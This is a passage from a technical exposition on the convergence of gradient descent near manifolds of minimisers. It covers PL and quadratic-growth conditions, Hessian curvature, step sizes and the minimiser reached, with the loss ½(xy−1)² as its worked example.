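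At the chosen minimiser, the Hessian has k eigenvectors of positive curvature. Requiring the gradient at nearby points to have no component along them gives k equations with independent derivatives, so by the implicit function theorem the solutions form a smooth manifold of codimension k. This manifold contains every nearby minimiser, since the gradient is zero at a minimiser. Rebjock and Boumal show that close to M almost all of the gradient lies in those k directions, so if the k components vanish, the whole gradient vanishes, and by the PL inequality the loss is zero. The manifold and the set of minimisers are therefore the same near the chosen minimiser, and quadratic growth gives the lower bound on the normal curvatures. The manifold has at most one derivative fewer than the loss.

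This explains the difficulty with the target 0, where the minimisers are two crossing axes. For the loss ½x²y², the curvature across the horizontal axis at (a, 0) is a², which tends to zero as a does, so no positive μ works in any neighbourhood of the origin. If a loss has two continuous derivatives and its set of minimisers crosses itself at a point, the loss cannot satisfy any of the four conditions at that point.

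#### Where the equivalence fails

The two new implications are false for functions with only one continuous derivative. Rebjock and Boumal give the example 2x² + x² sin(1/√|x|), which is at least x² and so has quadratic growth at 0. But it oscillates so fast that it has other local minima arbitrarily close to 0. At these minima the gradient is zero and the value is positive, so neither PL nor the error bound holds.

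For the other implication, they use x²y²/(x² + y²). Its minimisers are again the two axes, yet it satisfies the PL inequality near the origin with constant ½. The curvature across each axis is 2 right up to the crossing, so the curvature is discontinuous there. The squared distance to a filled square is another example, and its set of minimisers has corners.

The equivalence is also local, even for smooth losses, because quadratic growth over a large region doesn't exclude saddles. On the running example, quadratic growth holds in the whole plane with μ = ½ if we measure distance to the nearer branch of the hyperbola. At the origin, which is a saddle, the loss is ½ and the squared distance is 2, so the inequality holds with equality. PL and the error bound both fail there because the gradient is zero.

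### Which condition to check

For a least-squares model, PL is usually the easiest to verify, because K can be computed at any parameters without knowing where M is. When K has a zero eigenvalue but a formula or a symmetry gives the shape of the solution set, the Morse–Bott property is more useful, and we check it by comparing the rank of the Hessian with the codimension, as for the student with two exponential neurons.

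Quadratic growth doesn't involve derivatives of the loss, so it also applies to losses with kinks, but checking it requires the distance to M. It is often the quickest condition to refute. For the crossing axes, the point (ε, ε) is at distance ε from the nearest minimiser and has loss ½ε⁴, which is too small to satisfy quadratic growth with any fixed μ > 0 once ε is small enough.

The error bound uses the length of the gradient to give an upper limit on the distance to M, so it can be used to decide when to stop. At (2.025, 0.6) the gradient has length 0.454, and K is above 4 between this point and M, so M is at most 0.114 away. The actual distance is 0.103.

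Because the conditions are equivalent, an analysis can switch between them. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2025), in *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings*, study the effect of using known structure in the solutions to eliminate some of the parameters. They use the Morse–Bott constant to compare the curvature of the original and reduced problems, then switch to PL to derive convergence rates.

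### Curvature off M

Away from M, the residual terms in the Hessian no longer vanish. For the running example, their sum is (xy − 1) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose eigenvalues are 1 and −1. At (1.1, 1.1) the residual is 0.21, and JᵀJ has eigenvalues 2.42 and 0. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors here, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 2.42 + 0.21 = 2.63 and 0 − 0.21 = −0.21. At (0.9, 0.9) the residual is −0.19, and the eigenvalues are 1.62 − 0.19 = 1.43 and 0 + 0.19 = 0.19. In the direction parallel to M, the loss therefore curves downwards on the side away from the origin and upwards on the side nearer the origin.

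The bend of M accounts for these signs. Take a curve γ(t) that runs along M at unit speed and passes through the point w̄ in the tangent direction u at t = 0. Its velocity is always tangent to M, so the Hessian sends it to zero:

H(γ(t))γ′(t) = 0 for all t

If the loss has three derivatives, we can differentiate this equation at t = 0. Let T(u, u) be the rate at which H changes in direction u, applied to u. Then

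T(u, u) + Hγ″(0) = 0

The acceleration γ″(0) may have a tangent part, but H sends that part to zero. The normal part is II(u, u), where II is the second fundamental form of M. It points to the side towards which M curves in direction u, and it is longer where the bend is tighter. So T(u, u) = −H·II(u, u).

Now step off M by a small normal displacement v. The curvature in direction u was zero at w̄. Its change is the inner product of v with T(u, u), because third derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. To first order, the curvature at the new point is therefore

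uᵀH(w̄ + v)u ≈ −⟨II(u, u), Hv⟩

The vector Hv is approximately the gradient at w̄ + v. The tangent curvature is negative if this gradient points towards the side to which M bends, and positive if it points the other way.

At (1, 1) the hyperbola bends away from the origin with radius of curvature √2, so II(u, u) has length 0.71. The displacement (0.1, 0.1) gives Hv = (0.2, 0.2), of length 0.28, and the formula predicts a curvature in the tangent direction of −0.2 at (1.1, 1.1) and 0.2 at (0.9, 0.9). At (2, 0.5) the curve is straighter and II(u, u) has length 0.23. At the nearby point (2.025, 0.6) the predicted curvature is −0.10 and the actual curvature is −0.093. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is −0.124, slightly lower because its eigenvector is not exactly tangent.

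#### Negative eigenvalues arbitrarily close to M

Suppose that the loss has the Morse–Bott property and M bends at w̄, so that II(u, u) is not zero for some u. For v = ε·II(u, u) with a small ε > 0, the formula gives a tangent curvature of about −ε⟨II(u, u), H·II(u, u)⟩, which is negative because H is positive in every normal direction. This curvature approaches zero as ε does, but it remains negative for every small ε > 0.

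Gupta and Wojtowytsch (2024), in *Nesterov Acceleration in Benignly Non-Convex Landscapes*, state a version that needs only two derivatives and no condition on the normal curvatures. If M differs from its tangent plane inside some ball around a minimiser, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue somewhere in that ball. Other criteria use the second derivatives of a single output. For independent constraints, Wojtowytsch proves that negative eigenvalues occur arbitrarily close to a minimiser if ∇²fᵢ has rank above q for some output i. Liu and colleagues require a rank above 2q. The Hessian of xy has rank 2 and q is 1, so the example meets the first threshold but not the second.

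The loss can also be non-convex near a straight M. For the single exponential neuron a·exp(w) with target 0, the minimisers form the line a = 0, and the curvature across this line changes with w. At a = 0.1 and w = 0, the Hessian has eigenvalues of about 1.04 and −0.019. The negative eigenvalue shrinks with the square of the distance to the line, whereas a bend in M produces one that shrinks in proportion to the distance.

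In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) measured such eigenvalues while training a LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 3.3 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The direction of largest curvature was stable during training. When they fixed this direction at one training step and measured the curvature along it at other steps, the result followed the largest eigenvalue. The curvature along the direction of most negative curvature at step 2,500 was positive at many other steps. In that direction, the quadratic approximation to the loss became unreliable once the step size exceeded about 0.05, whereas in the direction of largest curvature it was still acceptable at a step size of 1.

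A tangent curvature that changes sign from one side of M to the other would produce this kind of instability. But the network had ReLU units and a softmax output. For such a network, M usually doesn't exist and need not be smooth when it does, so the measurements do not test the formula directly.

### Why negative curvature need not slow the descent

Near M, the gradient is almost perpendicular to M. Rebjock and Boumal show that if the Hessian changes at a bounded rate, the part of the gradient outside the steep directions shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance to M, while the whole gradient shrinks only in proportion to the distance. At (1.1, 1.1), the gradient has no component along the direction of negative curvature, (1, −1), so the iterates descend along the diagonal to (1, 1).

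Negative curvature pushes neighbouring paths apart. If we start slightly to one side of (1.1, 1.1) and take very small steps, the difference x − y grows by about 10 per cent before the path reaches M. This growth affects which minimiser the path reaches but hardly affects how fast the loss falls.

The PL constant can be good even when M is strongly bent. Wojtowytsch's example is ℓ(x, y) = ½(y − h(x))², whose minimisers are the graph of h. The derivative with respect to y alone gives ‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ (y − h(x))² = 2ℓ, so the PL inequality holds in the whole plane with μ = 1, however much h oscillates.

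#### The strong aiming condition

Gupta and Wojtowytsh work with a condition that describes the loss only along the line to the foot point w̄:

∇ℓ(w)·(w − w̄) ≥ ℓ(w) + ½μ‖w − w̄‖²

A strongly convex function satisfies an inequality of this form for every pair of points. Here it has to hold only for w and its foot point, so curvature along M does not enter directly. The condition implies PL with the same constant, because the left side is at most ‖∇ℓ‖d, so the loss is at most ‖∇ℓ‖d − ½μd², which is at most ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2μ). They need the stronger condition because they study methods with momentum, for which PL alone does not give faster convergence.

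Gupta and Wojtowytsh prove that if M is compact and the loss has positive curvature in every normal direction, then strong aiming holds wherever the loss is small enough. Along a straight line leaving M in a normal direction, the second derivative of the loss starts at or above the smallest normal curvature at the starting point, and by continuity it stays above half that value for some distance. The loss is therefore strongly convex along that part of the line, and the strong aiming condition is the usual inequality for a strongly convex function of one variable. When M is unbounded, as it usually is for neural networks, the same argument works locally, but the constant and the size of the neighbourhood can shrink to zero far along M.

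At a point (a, a) on the diagonal of the running example, the Hessian has curvature 3a² − 1 across M and 1 − a² along it, K is 2a², and the largest μ in the strong aiming condition is (a + 1)(3a − 1)/2.

| Point | Curvature across M | Curvature along M | K | Strong aiming constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.43 | 0.19 | 1.62 | 1.615 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
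| (1.1, 1.1) | 2.63 | −0.21 | 2.42 | 2.415 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 5.75 | −1.25 | 4.5 | 4.375 |

The loss is locally convex at (0.9, 0.9) and not at (1.1, 1.1), but both K and the strong aiming constant are larger at (1.1, 1.1). The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is therefore a poor guide to how well gradient descent performs. Even at (0.5, 0.5), where the loss curves downwards across M, the gradient points away from the foot point and both constants are positive. Strong aiming fails for a below 1/3, but the PL constant stays positive until a reaches 0.

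For losses with two continuous derivatives, PL implies strong aiming close to M, so the two conditions differ only farther from M. Gupta and Wojtowytsch show that they can differ everywhere if the second derivative does not exist at the minimum. Their example is ½x² + ½εx² sin(2R log|x|), which oscillates ever faster near its minimum at 0. For R = 2, it satisfies PL when ε is below 0.45, strong aiming when ε is below 0.24, and strong convexity only when ε is below 0.11.

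#### A test on a small network

To see whether strong aiming is realistic for neural networks, Gupta and Wojtowytsh trained a tanh network with 10 layers of width 35 on 100 random data points with 12 coordinates each. The labels came from a random teacher network with 7 layers of width 20. The trained network is heavily overparametrised, with more than 10,000 parameters. They trained it five times from different random starting points, for 10,000 passes through the data, and the final losses were between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹.

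Nobody knows the foot point of such a network, so they used the direction of the gradient instead of the direction to the nearest minimiser. They evaluated the loss along a line in that direction, up to a distance of 1 on either side, and estimated its derivatives from differences between nearby values. In general, the loss was convex along the line near the minimisers. The estimated strong aiming constants were consistently larger than the strong convexity constants from the second derivative. However, some runs showed convexity but not strong convexity, and in others the loss did not reach zero anywhere on the line.

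Gupta and Wojtowytsh attribute part of this to rounding errors and to the gradient being an imperfect substitute for the direction to M. Using the gradient also makes the test easier to pass. Near M the gradient is Hv, which scales each component of the displacement v by its curvature, so the line runs mostly along the steepest normal directions. It therefore gives little information about the constant μ, which depends on the flattest normal direction. The smallest eigenvalue of K would measure μ directly, and with 100 data points and a single output, K is only a 100 × 100 matrix.

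## Small steps: the rate of convergence and the minimiser reached

Close to M, the gradient is almost perpendicular to M, so each step goes mostly towards M and slightly along it. The normal part of the step determines how fast the loss falls, and the tangential part determines which minimiser the iterates approach. We can calculate both when the step size is below the stability limit.

### One step in two parts

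Let w̄ be the foot point of the current parameters w, let v = w − w̄ be the normal displacement, and let H be the Hessian at w̄. *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions* shows that if the loss has three continuous derivatives, then near any given point of M

∇ℓ(w) = Hv + ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ C‖v‖²

for some constant C. H sends normal vectors to normal vectors, so one step changes the displacement from v to about v − ηHv. Write vᵢ for the component of v along the eigenvector with curvature λᵢ. Up to second-order terms, a step replaces it by

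(1 − ηλᵢ)vᵢ

which is the one-variable calculation again, once for each normal direction. Since Hv has no tangential component, all movement along M comes from ε.

A model with one output has a single normal curvature λ, and at a signed distance ν from M the loss is about ½λν². If λ varies along M, so does the loss at a fixed ν, and the gradient therefore has a tangential component of about ½ν²∇λ, where ∇λ is the gradient of λ along M. One step moves the foot point by about −½ην²∇λ, towards minimisers with lower curvature.

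We can check this at (2.025, 0.6), where ν = 0.103 and the foot point is (2, 0.5). The sharpness changes along the hyperbola at the rate 2(x² − y²)/√(x² + y²), which is 3.64 at the foot point. The formula gives a tangential component of 0.0193, and the actual value is 0.0195.

### The best fixed step size

Let μ be the smallest normal curvature, λ the largest, and κ = λ/μ the condition number. Every normal error shrinks if ηλ < 2, but the error with the largest multiplier in absolute value shrinks most slowly and sets the long-run rate. The multiplier 1 − ηλᵢ is linear in λᵢ, so its absolute value is largest at λᵢ = μ or λᵢ = λ.

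As η increases from zero, both multipliers fall from 1, but 1 − ηλ falls faster and becomes negative first. The best compromise is the step size at which the two have equal size and opposite signs:

1 − ημ = ηλ − 1, so η = 2/(λ + μ)

At this step size, both multipliers have absolute value (λ − μ)/(λ + μ) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

For large κ this is about 1 − 2/κ, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 1.15κ steps. The smaller step η = 1/λ has the multiplier 1 − 1/κ and needs about 2.3κ steps. The best fixed step is at most about twice as fast and is very close to the stability limit ηλ = 2. For κ = 100, ηλ is 1.98, so underestimating the sharpness by 2 per cent is enough to make the error along the steepest direction grow.

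With one output there is only one normal curvature, so κ = 1 and the best step removes the first-order error completely. Starting from (1.1, 1.1) with η = 0.5, three steps of gradient descent take the residual xy − 1 from 0.21 to −0.031, then −0.0007, then −0.0000004. On the diagonal x = y, each new residual is about −¾ times the square of the previous one.

Adding training examples worsens κ or leaves it unchanged. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, point out that a new example can only raise the largest singular value of J and lower the smallest. The example adds a row and a column to the tangent kernel K, so the old K is a principal submatrix of the new one. The extreme eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix lie at or beyond those of any principal submatrix.

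Late in a run, we can estimate μ from two successive values of the loss, without computing K. Once the flattest normal direction dominates, each step multiplies the loss by (1 − ημ)², provided η is below 2/(λ + μ). If η is 0.01 and the loss falls by 0.04 per cent per step, then 1 − ημ is 0.9998 and μ is about 0.02. If steeper directions still contribute, the estimate is too high.

### A bound that holds at a distance from M

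The multipliers describe small errors, while the PL inequality gives a weaker rate that holds throughout any region where we know its constant μ. Let L be an upper bound on the curvature of the loss in every direction at every point of the region. L is at least λ and usually larger, because the curvature can rise away from M.

Along a step, the loss first falls at the rate ‖∇ℓ‖², and the curvature then takes back at most a term in L:

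ℓₜ₊₁ ≤ ℓₜ − η‖∇ℓₜ‖² + ½Lη²‖∇ℓₜ‖² = ℓₜ − η(1 − ½ηL)‖∇ℓₜ‖²

If η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least ½. The PL inequality says that ‖∇ℓₜ‖² is at least 2μℓₜ, so

ℓₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ημ)ℓₜ

This argument doesn't require the loss to be convex or depend on the tangential movement. For step sizes between 1/L and 2/L, the bracket is smaller but still positive. Rebjock and Boumal use the resulting factor, 1 − 2ημ(1 − ½ηL), for all step sizes up to 2/L.

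The bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose that κ is 100 and L equals λ. At η = 1/L, the bound guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of a million within about 1,375 steps, while the multipliers give at most about 690. At the best fixed step size, the bound guarantees the same reduction only within 35,000 steps, while the multipliers give about 345. The bound is loose because its proof combines the largest curvature with the smallest, although no single direction has both. The bound is therefore a poor guide to choosing a step size, but it does guarantee convergence in regions where the quadratic approximation is inaccurate.

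### Why the iterates stay near M

Both rates assume that the iterates remain in a region with known constants. With some algorithms, the iterates can move along M and leave this region while the loss keeps falling. Rebjock and Boumal give an example with the loss exp(x)y², whose minimisers form the x-axis, and an update that replaces x by x − y² and leaves y unchanged. Every update lowers the loss, and the updates are small near the axis, but the iterates move along M towards ever lower curvature while their distance |y| from M stays the same.

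Gradient descent can't do this where the PL inequality holds, because it has to pay for distance with a reduction in the loss. The calculation is shortest for gradient flow, the continuous path with velocity −∇ℓ that gradient descent follows in the limit of very small steps. Along this path

d√ℓ/dt = −‖∇ℓ‖²/(2√ℓ) ≤ −√(μ/2)‖∇ℓ‖

because the PL inequality makes ‖∇ℓ‖ at least √(2μℓ). The speed of the flow is ‖∇ℓ‖, so integrating over time bounds the total distance:

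length of the path ≤ √(2ℓ₀/μ)

where ℓ₀ is the initial loss.

Suppose the PL inequality holds with constant μ in a ball around the starting point, and the ball's radius R is larger than √(2ℓ₀/μ). To leave the ball, the flow would first have to travel a distance of at least R inside it, which is more than the bound allows, so the flow stays in the ball forever. Because its path has finite length, it converges to a single point, where the loss is zero. This also proves that the ball contains a minimiser, which we did not assume.

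Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, states this as the criterion ℓ₀ < ½μR², where μ is the PL constant of the ball. It can be checked without knowing where M is. When it holds, gradient descent with a sufficiently small step also stays in the ball and converges to a minimiser in it.

In the running example, the PL constant of a ball is the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of the ball. The best choice of R is half the distance from the starting point to the origin, and the criterion becomes |xy − 1| < (x² + y²)/4. It holds at (a, a) for a between 0.82 and 1.41. Gradient flow reaches (1, 1) from (a, a) for every positive a, so the criterion is sufficient but far from necessary.

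For gradient descent, the same argument bounds the path length by √(2ℓ₀/μ)/(1 − ½ηL). At η = 1/L this is twice the bound for the flow, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove the same bound.

For a starting point at a small distance d from M, the initial loss is at most ½Ld². The flow therefore travels at most √(L/μ) times d, and we can keep it inside any chosen neighbourhood of a minimiser by starting close enough. Rebjock and Boumal prove the corresponding statement for gradient descent with any fixed step below 2/L. *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions* reaches a similar conclusion for the flow by bounding the speed of the foot point by a constant times the distance to M. This distance shrinks exponentially, so the foot point's total movement is finite. The speed bound is only first order, which is enough to show that the flow stays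 near its starting point but too crude to locate the endpoint.

Gradient descent started outside these neighbourhoods may not converge to a minimiser. The journal version of *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions* illustrates this with small ReLU networks. If every unit outputs zero on all the data, the gradient is zero and the parameters never change.

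### How close the endpoint is to the nearest minimiser

Since the path is short, the endpoint can't be far from the start. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi compare its distance with that of the nearest minimiser. They assume that the eigenvalues of K lie between μ and κμ throughout a ball around the starting point, that J changes at a bounded rate, and that the step size is small enough. The radius of the ball is 4√(2ℓ₀/μ), four times the bound for the flow. They prove three things:

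- The squared residual shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ½ημ per step.
- The whole path is at most 4√(2ℓ₀/μ) long.
- The endpoint is at most 4√κ times as far from the start as the nearest minimiser is.

The third statement follows from the second and a lower bound on the distance from the starting point to any minimiser. The outputs change by at most √(κμ) per unit of distance, so no minimiser is closer than √(2ℓ₀/(κμ)). Dividing the maximum length of the path by this distance gives 4√κ. With smaller steps, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi remove the factor 4 and need only a ball of radius √(2ℓ₀/μ).

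Whether gradient descent takes the shortest path, the question in their title, depends on κ. For κ = 100, the better bound allows the endpoint to be ten times as far from the starting point as the nearest minimiser is. In a linear model, however, gradient descent ends exactly at the nearest minimiser, whatever κ is. Every gradient is a combination of the rows of the data matrix, which are all perpendicular to the solution set, so the iterates never move along it.

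Even when the factor is close to 1, the endpoint can be far from the nearest minimisers. The two minimisers nearest to (3, 3) are 2.65 away from it. Gradient flow from (3, 3) stays on the diagonal by symmetry and ends at (1, 1), which is 2.83 away, only 7 per cent farther. However, (1, 1) is 1.73 away from each of the two nearest minimisers.

The same happens on a smaller scale near M. When gradient flow starts from (2.025, 0.6), √κ is about 1.11 in the smaller ball. An endpoint within 1.11 times the shortest distance could lie up to about 0.05 along M from the foot point, but gradient flow ends 0.0023 from it.

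### What convergence proofs for networks assume about the start

To apply these results to a network, we need a lower bound on K in a ball around the initial weights, and the ball must be larger when the initial loss is larger. Proofs establish this in different ways.

Liu and colleagues study wide networks. They draw all weights independently from a standard normal distribution and divide the input to each layer by the square root of the previous layer's width, so the size of the initial residuals and of K does not depend on the width. K hardly changes near such a start, so if its smallest eigenvalue is positive there, it remains positive along the whole path. The total distance to a minimiser does not shrink as the width m grows, but it is spread over more weights, so each weight changes only by roughly 1/√m.

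This proof requires very large widths, which grow like the radius of the ball to the power 6h + 2, where h is the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies the required width by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi instead put the condition on the data. Their network has one hidden layer of any width and fixed output weights, and training can start from any hidden weights. The slope of the activation must stay above a positive constant. This excludes ReLU and tanh, but adding a small linear term to either makes it satisfy the condition. The inputs must be linearly independent, so the number of training examples cannot exceed the input dimension.

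Chatterjee also requires linearly independent inputs but allows any fixed depth and width, with smooth and strictly increasing activations that are zero at zero. The proof relies on a special starting point:

1. Set the first layer's weights and all biases to zero. The network then outputs zero on every input, so the initial loss depends only on the labels.
2. Make all weights in the later hidden layers positive. The derivative of the output with respect to a first-layer weight is a sum of products of later weights, and with positive weights these products can't cancel.
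3. Make the output weights positive and large. This increases the smallest eigenvalue of K but leaves the initial loss unchanged, so for large enough output weights the criterion ℓ₀ < ½μR² holds.

The large output weights also make the loss steeper, so the permitted step size depends on them. Chatterjee does not prove that a single positive step size works for all such weights.

| Proof | Inputs | Network | Initial weights |
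|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | K positive at the start | every hidden layer very wide | independent Gaussian |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | linearly independent | one hidden layer, any width | any |
| Chatterjee | linearly independent | any fixed depth and width | zero, positive and large, by layer |

None of the three proofs covers the CIFAR-10 run. The run uses more images than there are numbers in each image, so the inputs can't be linearly independent, and its layers are far narrower than the first proof requires.

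Sometimes the starting point must also be away from a point where J is zero. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi study low-rank regression, in which the outputs are quadratic functions of a parameter matrix Θ and J is zero at Θ = 0, as it is at the origin for the product xy. They therefore require the singular values of the initial matrix to be within a factor of two of one another, at a scale that depends on the labels.

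### The endpoint for one output

For a start close to M, we can do better than a bound. In a model with one output, step t moves the foot point by about −½ηνₜ²∇λ, where νₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗv₀ and v₀ is the initial normal distance. To leading order λ and ∇λ stay constant during the run, so the total movement is a geometric series:

−½η∇λ · v₀²(1 + (1 − ηλ)² + (1 − ηλ)⁴ + …) = −½η∇λ · v₀²/(1 − (1 − ηλ)²)

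The denominator is ηλ(2 − ηλ), and one factor of η cancels:

total tangential shift ≈ −v₀²∇λ/(2λ(2 − ηλ))

As η tends to zero, the shift tends to −v₀²∇λ/(4λ), the result for gradient flow. So even gradient flow ends at a slightly flatter minimiser than the foot point, and larger steps increase the shift. It is twice as large as for gradient flow at ηλ = 1 and 20 times as large at ηλ = 1.9.

At ηλ = 1, gradient descent almost reaches M in one step. That step uses the full tangential gradient at the starting point, whereas along the flow this gradient shrinks continuously. Near ηλ = 2, the iterates jump from one side of M to the other and the error shrinks slowly. The tangential gradient depends on ν², so it has the same direction on both sides, and every jump moves the iterate the same way along M. At ηλ = 2 the series diverges, and we would need higher derivatives of the loss to find the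 endpoint.

The single exponential neuron a·exp(w) with target 0 provides a check on the formula. Its minimisers form a straight line, on which λ is exp(2w) and ∇λ is therefore 2λ. The formula predicts that under gradient flow w falls by v₀²/2, whatever its starting value. The exact flow satisfies dw/da = a, so w − a²/2 is constant and w falls by exactly a₀²/2, as predicted. The foot point moves even though M is straight, because λ changes along M.

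If λ is constant along M, the shift vanishes to this order. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a stronger result for generalised linear models, in which each output is an increasing function φ of a linear combination of the parameters. If the slope of φ stays between two positive constants and the step is small enough, gradient descent converges to the minimiser nearest to the start, even with many outputs, because every gradient is perpendicular to the solution set, as in a linear model.

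With several outputs, the errors in different normal directions interact. Let Tᵢⱼ be the rate at which entry (i, j) of the Hessian changes in a tangent direction u, with the normal eigenvectors at the foot point as axes. Summing the steps as before gives a shift along u of

−½ Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ − ηλᵢλⱼ)

where vᵢ now stands for the initial errors. With one output this reduces to the earlier formula. For very small steps the denominator is λᵢ + λⱼ, so for equal errors and equal T, a direction with curvature 1 moves the foot point 100 times as far as one with curvature 100, because its error lasts 100 times as long. Close to the stability limit, the steepest direction can dominate instead.

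### The hyperbola, solved exactly

For the loss ½(xy − 1)² we don't need the approximation. Let r = xy − 1 be the residual, c = x² − y² a measure of imbalance, and S = x² + y². Under gradient flow x changes at the rate −ry and y at the rate −rx, so

dc/dt = −2rxy + 2rxy = 0

The flow conserves c, and from any point with x + y > 0 it converges to the positive branch. The starting point, whether or not it is close to M, therefore determines the endpoint exactly. At the endpoint xy = 1, and since S² = c² + 4(xy)², the sharpness there is √(c² + 4).

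For gradient descent, substituting the update into the definitions of c and r gives

c′ = c(1 − η²r²)

r′ = r[1 − ηS + η²r(1 + r)]

with S = √(c² + 4(1 + r)²), so the pair (r, c) determines its own next value. The second equation contains the multiplier 1 − ηS and a correction for the finite step. At (2.025, 0.6) with η = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.554 and the correction adds 0.003, which gives the factor of 0.557 that we found by taking the step directly.

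The first equation shows how gradient descent departs from the flow. As long as η|r| stays below √2, |c| cannot grow. If gradient descent converges, it therefore ends at a minimiser no sharper than the one the flow reaches from the same start. From (3, 1), for example, the residual is 2 and c is 8, and the flow ends at a sharpness of 8.25. With η = 0.1, the first step reduces c to 7.68, and gradient descent ends at a sharpness of 7.94.

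We test the shift formula at the point of M with c = 4, which is about (2.058, 0.486). The sharpness there is S = √20 ≈ 4.47, so the stability limit is η = 0.447. We start at a normal displacement of v₀ = 0.1 from this point, away from the origin. A normal displacement v₀ multiplies c by 1 − v₀²/S, where S is the sharpness at the foot point, so the starting point has c = 3.991. The flow conserves c, so it reaches M at a point with c = 3.991, which is 0.22 per cent below the value at the original foot point. For gradient descent with step size η, the shift formula predicts a relative fall of 2v₀²/(S(2 − ηS)).

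| Step size η | ηλ at the first foot point | Fall in c, formula | Fall in c, exact recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient flow | 0 | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.40% | 0.41% |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 0.68% | 0.70% |
| 0.4 | 1.79 | 2.12% | 2.11% |
| 0.44 | 1.97 | 13.9% | 6.1% |

The formula is accurate up to η = 0.4, where the fall is nearly ten times that of the flow. At this step size, starting on the other side of M, with v₀ = −0.1, gives a fall of 1.9 per cent instead of 2.1, because the terms the formula leaves out depend on the sign of v₀.

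At η = 0.44 the formula predicts more than twice the actual fall. It treats the sharpness λ as constant, but the movement along M lowers it from 4.47 to about 4.26. This raises 2 − ηλ from 0.03 to 0.13, so the oscillations die out sooner than they would if λ were constant. The formula is reliable only if the total shift changes ηλ by much less than 2 − ηλ.

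## What to do when the loss grows more slowly than quadratically

All the rates so far require the smallest normal curvature μ to be positive. If we change the target in the running example from 1 to 0, the loss becomes ½x²y² and its minimisers are the two axes. The normal curvature falls to zero where the axes cross. Quadratic growth and the PL inequality both fail there, so the exponential rate no longer holds.

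### Gradient descent near the crossing

The gradient of ½x²y² is (xy², x²y). From a start with x = y the two coordinates stay equal, and each step replaces x by x(1 − ηx²). The multiplier approaches 1 as x shrinks, so progress slows down. To find out by how much, consider 1/x². For small x, one step increases it by about 2η, so after many steps it is about 2ηt, and

x ≈ (2ηt)^(−1/2), ℓ = ½x⁴ ≈ 1/(8η²t²)

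Optimisation theorists call this sublinear convergence because it is slower than linear convergence. In linear convergence, each step reduces the error by at least a fixed factor, so the error falls exponentially. With η = 0.1, gradient descent on the diagonal takes about 3.5 million steps to reach a loss of 10⁻¹², whereas near (1, 1) with target 1 it takes about 60 steps to get there from a loss of ½.

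Gradient flow conserves c = x² − y², as it does for target 1. If c is positive, the path ends at (√c, 0) on the horizontal arm of the cross, where the curvature across the axis is c. Close to the arm, y shrinks like exp(−ct) and the loss like exp(−2ct). If c is negative, the path ends on the vertical arm, and x shrinks like exp(−|c|t).

Only starts with c = 0 lead to the origin, and the set of such starts has zero area in the plane. But convergence is also slow from starts close to the diagonal. From (1, 0.99), where c is 0.02, gradient descent with η = 0.1 behaves almost as it does on the diagonal for a few hundred steps before the loss begins to fall exponentially. The loss takes about 5,000 steps to reach 10⁻¹².

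The same two cases occur in matrix problems. *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (Xiong, Ding and Du, 2023) studies learning a matrix of rank r as a product of two factors with k > r columns each. If both factors are the same matrix, which corresponds to x = y, the squared error after t steps is at least of order 1/t². If the factors are separate matrices F and G, gradient descent converges exponentially. The rate depends on the smallest eigenvalue of FᵀF − GᵀG, the matrix counterpart of c, and convergence is slow when the initial weights are small.

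Xiong and colleagues therefore increase the imbalance between the factors once the run is near a solution. With two parameters, for example, this would mean replacing (0.1, 0.1) with (1, 0.01). The product is still 0.01, but c rises from 0 to almost 1.

### Recognising the slow case in a run

Plotted against time, an exponentially falling loss is a straight line when only the loss axis is logarithmic, while a loss proportional to t^(−s) is a straight line of slope −s when both axes are logarithmic. If the loss grows like the p-th power of the distance to the minimiser, then under gradient flow the loss falls like t^(−p/(p−2)). A slope of −2 therefore suggests fourth-order growth, and a slope of −3 suggests third-order growth.

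Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, found the second case when they trained a sum of ReLU neurons to copy a single teacher neuron. With one neuron in the sum, the loss falls exponentially, but with two or more it falls like t⁻³. Their plots show the logarithm of the loss divided by the logarithm of the training time, which approaches −3 very slowly because the constant in front of t⁻³ still affects it at large t. Dividing the loss at step t by the loss at step 2t cancels this constant, and gives 4 if the loss falls like t⁻² and 8 if it falls like t⁻³.

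A loss curve that is straight on log-log axes does not prove that the minimiser is degenerate. If the normal curvatures are all positive but spread over many orders of magnitude, the directions converge one after another, and their combined loss can look like a power law for a long time. A step size close to the stability limit can also slow convergence.

The tangent kernel K helps to separate these cases. On the diagonal x = y of the loss ½x²y², K = 2x² ≈ 1/(ηt), so it halves whenever the number of steps doubles. At a minimiser with positive but widely spread curvatures, the eigenvalues of K level off above zero. Estimating μ from two successive losses takes less computation but does not separate the cases, because the estimate falls like 1/t whenever the loss follows a power law.

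### The ravine

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, show that changing the step size during the run can restore fast convergence. They assume fourth-order growth, which means that near a minimiser

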